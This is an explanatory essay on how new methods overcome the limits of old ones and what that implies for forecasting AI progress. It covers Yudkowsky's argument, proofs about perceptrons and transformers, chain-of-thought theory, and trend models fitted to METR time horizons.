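# How new methods make impossible tasks routine, and what this does to AI forecasts

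## The argument and its parts

People who forecast when artificial intelligence (AI) will manage some task tend to use one of two approaches. Some look at how hard the task is now, and expect it to take a long time if the best researchers are struggling with it. Others extrapolate, which means they continue a past trend. The argument about new methods, which applies to both approaches, is that future methods can reach results that present methods cannot reach with any amount of effort, so a task's current difficulty is weak evidence about when somebody will do it. A method here is a way of doing a task, such as an algorithm, a training technique, an instrument or a software tool, as distinct from the effort or computation that people put into it.

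Most current AI runs on neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers using examples until the outputs are right often enough. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and such models underlie chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the usual measure of computational effort. Researchers compare systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and many AI trend lines plot benchmark scores against time or compute.

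### What Yudkowsky was answering

The best-known form of the argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. He made it in "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", a blog post listed in MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, but it roughly means a system that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Yudkowsky was arguing more broadly against waiting for a clear sign that AGI is near before starting work on its safety. He thought no such sign would come, partly because "the future uses different tools".

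Yudkowsky had in mind heads of AI laboratories who explained in popular articles why AGI was decades away. Their reasons were that they did not know how to build it, saw every day how little common sense their systems had, and knew how many weeks of fiddling it took to get anything impressive out of present technology. His point about tools is a reply to the last reason. He asked people on Twitter how far back one would have to go before a single computer science graduate with the tools of 2017 could repeat, in a week, anything the whole research community could then do with neural networks. The most common answer was five years, which he thought was about right. Between 2012 and 2017 the field had gained faster graphics processors, Google's TensorFlow library for building networks, and better methods for setting a network's starting numbers and adjusting them during training.

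This is weak evidence. Yudkowsky did not know the credentials of the people who answered, and he said himself that the rule was not literally universal. The evidence also mostly concerns how barely possible tasks become easy, and AGI in 2017 was not even barely possible. He offered only one observation about how impossible tasks become possible, which was that the very laborious projects of 2017 had been impossible in 2012. That is relevant, but it covers only five years of fast progress in one field.

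He also argues that work at the frontier feels hard every year, including the year before a breakthrough, because nobody pays an expert well to do what a student can do in a week. This argument does not depend on the number five. A researcher's complaint that her work is hard is evidence of how far off the goal is only if she is more likely to make it at one distance than at another. If she would complain with probability 0.99 when the goal is fifty years off and 0.95 when it is two years off, hearing the complaint multiplies the odds of fifty years against two by only 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04.

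Those figures are invented, and the argument depends on whether the second is really that high. It may be lower for insiders. Yudkowsky granted that the physicist Enrico Fermi knew the first nuclear reactor was coming three months before he ran it. On this account, an outsider's sense of difficulty is almost worthless as evidence, but a complaint from someone inside the leading project is still some evidence.

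Yudkowsky concluded that an honest forecast for AGI has to span a very wide range of dates, not that AGI was close. He pointed out that people had also been saying "fifty years" sixty years earlier, so hearing it is no sure sign that AGI is about to arrive.

### Three claims that need separate support

People who talk about better future tools usually make three claims without separating them. The first is that the present method's ceiling, the best result it can give however much effort people spend, is below the goal. The second is that somebody will find a better method within the forecast period. The third is that this method will break the trend. Either of the first two claims can be true even if the next one is false.

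When a method reaches its limit, a better one may not follow. No telegraph cable can carry a message faster than light, and no later device can either, because the limit is a law of nature. In other cases, a new method can overcome the limit but takes too long to arrive. Alchemists could not make gold by chemistry, and nuclear physics made it possible only centuries later.

A new method can replace an old one without progress jumping ahead of its earlier trend. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of historical cases from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, includes telecommunications between 1840 and 2015, measured by bandwidth multiplied by distance. Engineers changed technologies more than once in that time, including from copper cables to optical fibre, but the group found no point more than ten years ahead of the earlier trend. It also found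 no jump that large for AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, but that finding is weak because the group had only two years of earlier results to extrapolate from.

The case against adjusting forecasts for new methods starts with the point that extrapolating a whole field's best results, whatever method produced them, already extrapolates the past supply of new methods. If that supply stays steady, the forecast needs no correction. Yudkowsky's argument clearly works against a laboratory head who imagines building AGI with this year's software. Whether it also works against someone extrapolating the field's trend depends on the claim about breaks, which the essay does little to support.

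Even if all three claims are true, they also leave the timing open, because "a better method will arrive" is compatible with an arrival next March or in 2090.

### A worked example

Suppose a test has a pass mark of 80, and method A scores 60(1 − e^(−E/10)) after E units of effort. As effort grows, e^(−E/10) shrinks towards zero, so the score rises quickly at first, then slowly, and never reaches 60. Method B scores 95(1 − e^(−E/10)), which rises in the same way, but towards a ceiling of 95.

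| Effort E | Score with A | Score with B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37.9 | 60.1 |
| 18.5 | 50.6 | 80.1 |
| 30 | 57.0 | 90.3 |
| 40 | 58.9 | 93.3 |

Method A never passes, but method B does when 95(1 − e^(−E/10)) reaches 80. At that point e^(−E/10) = 15/95, so E = 10 × ln(95/15), or about 18.5.

Suppose a researcher has spent 40 units of effort on method A. She is 21 points short of passing, and her last 10 units raised her score by less than 2 points. If she assumes that rate will continue, she will say that passing needs about 110 more units. If she fits the curve properly, she will say that passing is impossible. The second answer describes method A more accurately but is a worse forecast, because anyone who uses method B can start from zero and pass with less than half the effort she has already spent.

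The shape of a chart of record scores is less obvious, because it depends on how much of the old effort carries over. If all 40 units carry over (the same data, computers and know-how serve both methods), the record jumps from 58.9 to 93.3 as soon as someone switches. If the users of B start from nothing, they trail the record for their first 9.7 units and then raise it by about 3.6 points per unit, compared with 0.1 under A, so the chart bends upward but doesn't jump.

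B might also improve more slowly. If it follows 95(1 − e^(−E/100)), it still passes, but at about 185 units of effort, and it trails A at equal effort until each has received about 100 units. A sensible funding committee could easily have dropped B by then.

The example assumes its conclusion by stipulating that method B exists and that its ceiling is 95. When nobody has found a method yet, a forecaster does not know whether it exists or what its ceiling would be.

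### What counts as a break

"Breaking the trend" needs a definition, and AI Impacts supplies a usable one. A discontinuity is abrupt progress far above what extrapolation predicted, and its size is the number of years by which the progress came early. The group's own illustration is a metric that stood at 600 and had been rising by 2 a year. Five years later a new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 is worth 200/2 = 100 years at the old rate, and it took 5 years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. In general:

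size of discontinuity = (new value − last value) / old yearly rate − years elapsed

AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything from 100 years up large.

The size of a discontinuity depends heavily on the old rate of progress, because the gain is divided by that rate. If the same metric had been rising by 20 a year, the gain of 200 would have been worth 10 years of progress, and the discontinuity would have been 5 years, too small for the group to count. A modest improvement can therefore produce an enormous discontinuity in a metric that barely moved for centuries, while a field that already moves fast needs a very large improvement to register. The count also depends on which curve is used for the past trend. AI Impacts counted eleven moderate discontinuities in the tonnage of large Royal Navy warships under its usual linear or exponential trends, and none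 under a hyperbolic one.

New methods can also have effects that this sum does not capture. Nuclear weapons are a clean example of a jump in level. They brought roughly 7,000 years of progress at once in energy released per weight of explosive. A change of slope is a lasting change in the rate of progress, and it can happen without a sudden gain. After the printing press, the doubling time of book production in Western Europe fell from 104 years to 43. A jump in level and a change of slope can also happen together. In 1956 the Fairey Delta 2, a British jet, set an airspeed record that was 19 years ahead of trend, and the record's average growth rose from 16 to 129 miles per hour per year.

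Making something already possible cheaper is another kind of change. Scribes could make books before the printing press, but the real price of a book fell steeply after it arrived. For nuclear weapons, AI Impacts found no clear gain in cost-effectiveness, though on weak evidence, so a huge jump on one measure can occur with little change on another.

Yudkowsky's rule about the student and the week is about how much effort it takes to reproduce a result. When a student repeats a five-year-old result in a few days, the best score on the benchmark does not change. Someone could therefore accept the rule and still expect the best scores to continue on their earlier trend.

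### Wright, Rutherford and Fermi

Yudkowsky leaned on three historical anecdotes, and they do not all survive a check equally well.

Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother Orville in 1901, two years before they flew, that powered flight was fifty years away. Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions* quotes this from a speech he gave in Paris in November 1908 on accepting a gold medal. Other recollections differ. In a passage that appears in Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years*, Wilbur remembered expecting men to fly some day, but "not within our lifetime", and Orville later gave the figure as a thousand years. The brothers gave all these accounts after they had flown, but the accounts agree that Wilbur thought flight was far off, so the anecdote holds up apart from the exact number. The flights of 17 December 1903 are not in doubt, and the longest lasted 59 seconds,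 according to *The Beginning of Human Flight*.

Wilbur's forecast also fits the argument about tools rather well. The 1901 glider lacked lift, and the brothers suspected the figures they had inherited, either the measurements of the German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal or a standard coefficient in the lift formula. Wilbur was estimating how far off flight was from what he could do with bad data, just before he and Orville obtained more accurate figures.

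The Rutherford story needs more correction. Yudkowsky wrote that in 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who had discovered the atomic nucleus, called net energy from atomic fission "moonshine". Rutherford did use the word. Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968) reprints a summary of the speech from the journal *Nature*, in which hopes of power from "atomic transmutations" are "the merest moonshine". But he was talking about the laborious process of transmuting atoms by firing particles at them. He cannot have meant fission, which Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered only in December 1938, as OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history page, confirms.

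Rutherford may also have hedged. Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1* reports that he added the proviso "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". According to a biography that Szilard's editors quote, he doubted that anyone would ever control atomic energy for commercial use. If he included the proviso, he was correctly describing the limits of particle bombardment, but if he didn't, he was wrongly ruling out every future method.

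Later events support Yudkowsky's argument better than the story he told. The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in a newspaper and then realised that an element that released two neutrons for each one it absorbed could sustain a chain reaction. This was a new method because the reaction would supply its own projectiles, but Szilard knew of no element that would work. He suspected beryllium, partly because a published value for the mass of helium was wrong. On 21 December 1938, the same month that Hahn and Strassmann made the discovery he needed, he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent because he could not make the process work.

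Fermi's case is the weakest illustration of the tools argument. Yudkowsky says Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he achieved one. The figure rests on Leo Szilard's memory of a conversation, taped decades later. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the companion site to Yudkowsky's co-written 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recounts that the physicist Isidor Rabi asked Fermi what he meant by a "remote possibility", and Fermi answered "10 percent".

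The timing matters more, because according to a recollection on Web of Stories, nobody yet knew at the end of January 1939 whether splitting uranium released the extra neutrons that a chain reaction requires. Fermi was guessing at a fact of nature that had not been measured, and Szilard and a colleague had measured it by early March. He was not assuming that a chain reaction was far off because it was hard with his current tools. Anderson, a member of the team that built the reactor, dates the first self-sustaining reaction to 2 December 1942, which makes the gap nearly four years. Yudkowsky added that Fermi, a year after the first remark, put net power from fission fifty years away. Yudkowsky admitted that he had not kept a citation for this, and without one the claim should carry no weight.

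Even three perfect anecdotes can't show how often such misjudgements happen. Suppose an invention has a constant 2% chance of arriving in any given year. The expected wait is then always fifty years, even on the day before it arrives. In about 4% of cases (1 − 0.98²), the invention will arrive within two years of a forecast of "fifty years", though the forecaster made no error. Wright's pessimism had an identifiable cause that he was about to remove, so his case is probably more than bad luck. But to tell bad luck from bad judgement in general, we would also need to count the fifty-year forecasts that turned out about right.

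## Proofs that some methods cannot do some tasks

Forecasters can usually only guess at a method's limits. When scores stop improving, the method may have reached its limit, or people may have given up on it too early. For a few methods, though, mathematicians have proved that certain tasks are impossible regardless of effort. These proofs are the strongest evidence that a current method cannot reach a goal.

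### One layer and exclusive-or

The simplest proof concerns the single-layer perceptron, a kind of neural network from the 1950s. With two inputs, x₁ and x₂, it multiplies each by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the sum is above a threshold t and 0 otherwise. Training can change only the two weights, w₁ and w₂, and the threshold. Exclusive-or is the task of outputting 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 when both are 0 or both are 1. A perceptron that managed it would have to meet four conditions at once:

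| Inputs (x₁, x₂) | Correct output | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 ≤ t |
| (1, 0) | 1 | w₁ > t |
| (0, 1) | 1 | w₂ > t |
| (1, 1) | 0 | w₁ + w₂ ≤ t |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. The top condition makes t zero or positive, so 2t is at least as large as t, and w₁ + w₂ must be greater than t. That contradicts the bottom condition, so no weights will work. The proof doesn't depend on the amount of training data or computing power, so more of either can't help. A perceptron can get at most three of the four cases right, which it does with both weights at 1 and the threshold at 0.5.

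Adding one more layer solves the problem. Two units, a and b, read the inputs with weights of 1. Unit a has a threshold of 0.5, so it outputs 1 when at least one input is 1. Unit b has a threshold of 1.5, so it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. A final unit computes a − b and outputs 1 if the result is above 0.5, which happens only when exactly one input is 1.

| Inputs | a | b | a − b | Output |
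|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert made limits of this kind famous in their book *Perceptrons* (1969), and their theorems went well beyond two inputs. The perceptrons they studied could have a first layer of fixed detectors, each connected to some of the points in a picture. They proved that to tell whether the number of black points is odd, a perceptron needs at least one detector connected to every point. With two points, this task is exclusive-or. To tell whether a figure is all in one piece, the number of points a detector must be connected to grows without limit as the picture gets larger.

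Minsky and Papert did not prove that networks with several trained layers fail at these tasks. No such proof was possible, because the small network above succeeds at one of them, and Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had shown in 1943 that layered threshold units can compute any expression in propositional logic. Minsky and Papert only judged that extending their work to layered networks would be sterile, and they left it to later research to confirm or reject this. In 1969 researchers lacked a good way to train the extra layers. Backpropagation, which works out how much each weight contributed to an error, became widely known only in 1986.

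### Sorting without comparing

A program that can learn about a list only by comparing two items at a time to see which comes first can still sort it, but a well-known theorem limits how fast. A list of n different items can start in n! orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), and the program has to distinguish them all because each needs a different rearrangement. Each comparison has two possible results, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2^k orders. In the worst case the program therefore needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons, which grows in proportion to n log n. For a million items, this minimum is about 18.5 million comparisons, regardless of how the programmer chooses which items to compare.

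Radix sort gets below that number because it never compares two items. To sort a million six-digit numbers, it deals them into ten piles by their last digit, stacks the piles in order, and repeats this for each digit to the left. Numbers that share a digit keep their order from the earlier rounds. With 32, 21, 12 and 31, the first round gives 21, 31, 32, 12 and the second gives 12, 21, 31, 32. The million numbers take six rounds, or six million placements. The theorem is still true, but it does not cover a program that reads digits, because reading a digit has ten possible results and a comparison has only two.

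The gain is modest, about threefold if a placement takes as much work as a comparison, and it disappears for 19-digit numbers, which need 19 million placements. So a method can avoid the limit set by a theorem without changing much in practice.

### Transformers that answer at once

For current AI, the relevant proofs concern the transformer, the type of neural network inside nearly all large language models. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a fixed number of layers to produce the next token. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains that information can take only as many steps as there are layers, so a longer question makes the computation wider but no deeper. This is a handicap when each step of a task depends on the one before.

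Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer that answers without first writing out intermediate steps can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, assuming that the precision of its internal numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. A problem is in TC⁰ if it can be solved by circuits of a fixed depth whose number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input's length. The gates may take a majority vote of their inputs.

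Many problems that an ordinary computer solves quickly, including systems of linear equations, appear to lie outside TC⁰. This is unproven, because nobody has shown that TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) still lists that question as open. Most researchers would be astonished if the two classes were equal, but the limits on transformers mostly depend on the assumption that they differ.

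One limit can be proved without such an assumption. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved that if precision stays fixed, a fixed-depth transformer that answers without intermediate steps can solve only problems in AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits have no majority gates. Such circuits cannot tell whether a long string of bits contains an odd number of ones. This is Minsky and Papert's odd-or-even task, but the limit here applies to a much more powerful network.

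These theorems concern exact answers on long enough inputs. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that a transformer may easily solve the same problems when the inputs are short. A benchmark with short questions, or one that gives credit for 90% accuracy, could therefore fail to reveal the limit.

### What written steps add

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a language model writes before its answer. Each token the model writes becomes part of its next input, so it can run its layers again on results it has already computed. Li and colleagues proved that a transformer can imitate any circuit with T gates by writing T steps. At each step, the transformer looks up one gate's two inputs in the text so far, computes the gate's value, and writes it down for later steps to use.

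How much a chain of thought adds to a transformer's power depends on the number of steps. A chain of T yes-or-no tokens has 2^T possible versions. If T grows only like log₂ n for an input of length n, there are about n versions, and a shallow circuit can check them all in parallel, so the chain adds little. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, found that the power increases when the number of steps grows in proportion to the input's length. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of that length, a slightly idealised transformer can solve exactly the problems in P.

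A person can track five cups in a row through a long series of rearrangements by noting where the cups are after each move. Computer scientists widely conjecture that this task is outside TC⁰. When Li and colleagues trained small transformers on a version of it, the ones that answered at once mostly scored about 20%, no better than picking one of five positions at random, but the ones that wrote out each intermediate arrangement solved it.

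The experiment also checked whether the written steps helped the second group only by giving it more to learn from. Some transformers received the intermediate arrangements as extra training targets but could not write them down and read them back. They did much worse than the transformers with a chain of thought, especially when they had few layers.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, studied evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving linear equations. If the usual conjecture holds, a transformer of fixed depth that answers at once must grow faster than any power of the problem's length to solve these tasks. With written steps, five layers of constant width are enough for arithmetic of any length. In experiments on these tasks and two puzzles about sequences, three-layer transformers that wrote out steps were almost perfect on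 all four, while models that answered directly mostly scored below 60%, even with up to five layers. After training on expressions with at most 15 operators, the step-writing model still did well with 16 to 18. The step-writing models were trained extensively, though, on sets of a million worked examples each.

The most commonly cited practical case is adding large numbers. *Show Your Work* (Nye et al., 2021) reported that language models which struggled to add long integers in one go did much better when they wrote out the intermediate steps. Addition is inside TC⁰, so the theorem does not explain this improvement. Li and colleagues note that even adding n different n-bit numbers is in TC⁰, which means a wide enough transformer could in principle do it without intermediate steps. Writing out the steps probably made addition easier to learn, rather than possible.

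### Results from 2025 and 2026

Chain of thought has limits of its own. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025), by Bavandpour and colleagues, proves minimum lengths for the chain without relying on any conjecture, though for a simplified transformer in which each step looks at only a few tokens. In that model, the odd-or-even task, multiplication and finding a median all need a number of steps at least proportional to the input's length, according to the summary in *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026). A user who cuts the chain short to save money may run into these limits.

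The earlier proofs show only that suitable weights exist. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) examines whether training finds them. Transformers can also get around their fixed depth without writing text, by looping their internal results back through the same layers. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) covers these looped transformers and cites earlier proofs that they can match the deterministic computations of a chain of thought in the same number of rounds.

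He and colleagues quantified the limit. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach on it, and they prove that a transformer cannot exceed that ceiling if filler, or other text that ignores the chain's content, replaces its chain. For a task much like the cups, they put the ceiling at the accuracy of guessing. This also depends on the conjecture, because if it were false, a shallow circuit could solve the task. Small transformers with a chain solved the task at every length the researchers tested, from 8 to 128 moves, and dropped to chance without the chain.

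They also erased the chains of openly available language models on MATH-500 and AIME, two sets of competition-style mathematics problems, and accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody knows the best score a transformer could get on either benchmark without a chain. The models tested had learned to rely on a chain, so they might do badly without one even on problems that a different transformer could answer at once.

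Developers now train language models called reasoning models to use a long chain of thought, usually by reinforcement learning (training by reward). The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) credits this extra computation with particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science.

### What a forecaster can infer

Each of these theorems covers a precisely defined class of methods, and people got past it by using methods outside that class. They trained a second layer, read digits instead of comparing numbers, or fed a model's output back into it. A field usually has methods outside any such class. Merrill and Sabharwal say in their 2022 paper that a transformer which conditions on its own earlier output falls outside their setup. They also suggested that the theorem pointed to a "potential inherent weakness of the scaling paradigm",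 the practice of training ever larger models. Anyone who read this as a forecast for language models would have missed that researchers were already getting those models to write out their steps.

The proofs do not help forecasters predict when a way around a limit will come into use, because the dates vary so much. Operators of punched-card machines were using radix sort by the 1920s, before electronic computers existed. Chain of thought was also in use before the 2022 theorem, but backpropagation became widely known 17 years after *Perceptrons*.

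These examples are also famous partly because someone found a way around the limit, so they can't show how often that happens. Some theorems cover every possible program. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Engineers can write tools that answer the question for many useful programs, but that is a different task. Before discounting an impossibility proof, a forecaster needs to check how broad a class of methods it covers and whether the goal requires the exact task in the theorem.

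### The objection from brute force

One could object that hardly any of this concerns real impossibility. Scott (2022) describes this objection on the blog Astral Codex Ten, in a review of a 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy. A program could play perfect Go by searching every line of play. AIXI, a hypothetical AI design, would excel at almost anything with infinite computation. On this view, new methods only reduce the computation needed for tasks that were already possible, and a forecast that includes such reductions has allowed for them.

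The objection fails for the perceptron, since no choice of weights lets a single unit compute exclusive-or. It is correct about sorting and about transformers. Feng and colleagues accept that a transformer of fixed depth can solve their tasks directly if it is large enough. The crudest way to do this is with a lookup table that has an entry for every possible question. Five cups have 120 rearrangements, so for a list of 40 moves the table needs 120⁴⁰ entries, or about 10⁸³, which is more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Writing down the arrangement after each move takes only 40 steps. Better fixed-depth designs are far smaller than the table, but if the conjecture is right, they also grow faster than any power of the list's length.

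Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years. At that rate, a method that cuts the computation needed by a factor of S lowers the cost as much as waiting 2.5 × log₂ S years for cheaper hardware. A factor of ten is equivalent to about 8 years of waiting, and a factor of a million to about 50.

Go has roughly 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, and in 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations. At one operation per position, visiting them all would have cost 2 × 10¹⁵³ dollars. Even if physics allowed hardware to keep improving, the price would have to keep halving for almost 1,200 years to reach a billion dollars. Calling full search "possible" is accurate but doesn't help anyone forecasting the next fifty years. AlphaGo instead combined neural networks with a selective search, and it beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

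The more serious part of the objection is that forecasts already account for better algorithms. Cotra's model assumed that these would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. Scott quotes Yudkowsky's reply, which applied that assumption to the past. It seemed to imply that someone with only the techniques of 2006 could play professional-level Go using 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's computing power, which Yudkowsky thought absurd. Vanessa Kosoy, commenting on Yudkowsky's essay, asked whether alpha-beta pruning, a classic way of shortening a game search, could match AlphaGo with any reasonable advantage in computation.

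Mark Xu replied that more computation helps each algorithm within a certain range, with steeply diminishing returns above it, and that newer algorithms mainly extend the range. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reported from chess tests he had commissioned that modern software could have won the 1995 computer championship with about one-fiftieth of the computation the winner used. He gave no such figure for the playing strength of 2015, because the old algorithms basically could not scale that far.

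Methods A and B from the earlier example behave in the same way. Method A needs 2.4 times as much effort as B to reach 50 points, 4.2 times as much to reach 59, and 6.4 times as much to reach 59.9. No amount of effort gets A to 60 points. A single figure for how much effort a new method saves therefore applies to only one level of performance and understates the saving at higher levels.

That is a good argument against assuming that old methods plus enough computation will reach any target. It is a weaker argument against a forecast based on a whole field's best results, because researchers may keep finding algorithms that suit whatever computing power they have. Kosoy interpreted Xu's answer this way, and she saw that anyone holding this view would have to explain why performance should rise smoothly with computation when the algorithms along the way are so different.

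## Models of how separate advances add up to a trend

Arithmetic partly answers Kosoy's puzzle. Sudden advances add up to a smooth curve if they are small and numerous, and to a series of jumps if they are large and rare. Both kinds of field can have the same average growth, so a forecaster can't tell from the average alone which kind she is dealing with.

### Many small gains or a few large ones

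Suppose the best performance on some measure grows 1,000-fold in ten years. On a log₁₀ scale, where each unit is a factor of ten, that is a rise of 3, or 0.3 a year. One field gets there through about 102 gains of 7% each, and another through three tenfold gains. In both fields the gains arrive independently and at random, at a constant average rate. If λ gains arrive in an average year and each adds g to the logarithm, then a single year's growth has

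average = λg, and standard deviation = g√λ

where the standard deviation measures how far a typical year falls from the average.

| | 102 gains of 7% | Three tenfold gains |
|---|---|---|
| Average growth per year (log₁₀) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Standard deviation, one year | 0.09 | 0.55 |
| Share of years with no gain | 0.004% | 74% |
| Standard deviation, ten years | 0.30 | 1.73 |

Extrapolation works well in the first field, where ten-year growth will fall between about 250-fold and 4,000-fold roughly 95% of the time. In the second field, the same forecast of 1,000-fold growth is right on average but nearly useless in practice, because there is a 20% chance of a tenfold improvement or less over the decade and an 18% chance of a 100,000-fold improvement or more.

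That assumes the forecaster knows the true rate, which is hard to estimate reliably from three events. A standard 95% interval after counting three gains in a decade runs from 0.6 to 8.8 gains per decade, which corresponds to growth of between fourfold and nearly 600-million-fold. After 102 small gains, the same calculation gives a range of 280-fold to 4,300-fold.

A survey of discontinuities could easily miss the difference between these fields. AI Impacts requires a discontinuity to be worth ten years of progress. In a field that improves by 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, a tenfold gain is worth only 3.3 years. Measured against the field's long-run exponential trend, a single gain would have to be more than 1,000-fold to count. So even if a survey finds no discontinuities in a fast-moving field, all of the field's progress could have come from three jumps.

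A chart can also look misleadingly smooth because gains take time to spread. If each tenfold gain spreads evenly over three years (on the log scale), the standard deviation of yearly gains falls from 0.55 to 0.30 and the share of flat years from 74% to 30%. But the standard deviation over ten years falls only from 1.73 to 1.64, because slow adoption doesn't make the next discovery more certain.

Averaging also hides jumps. Suppose an index averages the logarithms of performance on 100 independent tasks, each of which advances by rare tenfold gains. The standard deviation of its yearly gain is only 0.055, so the index looks regular, even though each task makes no progress in three years out of four. Someone forecasting one of those tasks can't assume it will advance as steadily as the index. If a single new method improves most of the tasks at once, they are no longer independent and the index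 jumps too.

### Overlapping S-curves

Most methods improve along something like an S-curve, with a slow start, a fast middle and a flat end near the ceiling. The usual formula is the sigmoid, σ(x) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ). When x is very negative, σ(x) is almost equal to eˣ, so growth is exponential. At x = 0, the inflection point, the curve reaches half its ceiling and stops accelerating. Growth then slows as the curve approaches 1.

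A chain of S-curves can follow an exponential trend if a new method takes over whenever the old one flattens. If each method has a ceiling ten times as high as the last one's and takes over 3.3 years later, record performance grows about 1,000-fold in a decade. This growth is exponential because the intervals and ratios are equal, which S-curves don't guarantee. If the next method takes fifteen years to arrive, or raises the ceiling by only 50%, the trend ends.

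The early part of an S-curve gives little warning of the bend. Rearranging the formula gives σ(x) = eˣ(1 − σ(x)), so a method that has reached 5% of its ceiling is 5% below the exponential it started on, and at 20% it is 20% below. Nobody could detect a 5% shortfall in noisy data. By the time the bend is obvious, the method has used up a good part of its range.

### A product of sigmoids fitted to AI

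Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, apply this idea to the best-known trend line in AI. Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR), a group that tests AI systems, estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR concluded that horizons had grown exponentially since 2019, doubling about every seven months. Ge and colleagues suggest that progress came first from larger models and more data, until these became too expensive to scale, and then from training models to reason.

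They treat overall capability as a product of sigmoids, because reasoning multiplies what a good base model can already do. Their theorem covers a simplified version with k technologies whose inflection points lie α apart, where α is at least 2:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

Before time 0, f stays within a factor of five of a constant multiple of e^(kx). Between the first and last inflection points, it roughly follows exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²). After the last inflection point, at kα, it stays between 1/4 and 1.

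With three technologies and α = 4, f grows about 81,000-fold between times 0 and 4, then 2,900-fold, 56-fold and 2-fold over the next three intervals of the same length. Growth is roughly exponential for a while, but its rate drops each time a technology matures. On a log chart, the curve bends downward from the beginning.

The theorem guarantees a plateau because it assumes a fixed number of technologies, and in any field a finite number of finite gains has a finite total. It is useful because it describes the approach to the plateau, which a forecaster could mistake for steady exponential growth. It cannot show whether the number of technologies is actually limited.

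Ge and colleagues then fit a single sigmoid to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point is 6 June 2025, which had already passed. Its mean squared error is 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. The comparison favours the sigmoid, as they acknowledge, because they chose their curve to minimise squared errors in the horizon itself, while METR minimised errors in its logarithm. Squared errors in raw time depend almost entirely on the last few models, since a ten-minute error counts the same for GPT-2, whose horizon was only seconds long, as for GPT-5.

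They also fit a two-part model in which the horizon is proportional to b × (1 + γr), where b is a sigmoid for base capability, r is a sigmoid for reasoning that applies only to reasoning models, and γ sets how much reasoning matters. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base capability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The model's forecasts stay close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flatten. They conclude that exponential growth will end if breakthroughs stop, but they present this as a plausible alternative and don't claim to have refuted METR.

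Later models have exceeded the ceiling implied by the single sigmoid, which is twice its value at the inflection point. METR has since changed its task suite, so a fair check needs figures from the new one. On that suite, GPT-5, released two months after the supposed inflection in June, had a time horizon of 214 minutes. Even if the horizon had already been that long in June, the ceiling would be about 7 hours. METR then measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

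The two-part version's forecast was probably too low as well, but so was that of the exponential it tracks, because doubling every seven months from GPT-5's score gives only about 6.5 hours by February 2026. The two-part version also put the plateau later. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so its chart cannot yet show whether a plateau has arrived.

None of these readings refutes the general idea that AI progress is a product of S-curves. Someone who holds it can fit the new data by moving an inflection point or adding a third technology. That flexibility makes the idea hard to test and of little use for predicting dates. Ge and colleagues say that whether to expect another breakthrough as large as reasoning is a question for people who know the field.

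### Why a slightly worse version might come first

The mathematics does not determine how large or frequent the advances are. Paul Christiano argues on economic grounds in "Takeoff Speeds" (2018) that, for important technologies, they will mostly be small. The essay is about how quickly AI will go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated it almost paragraph by paragraph.

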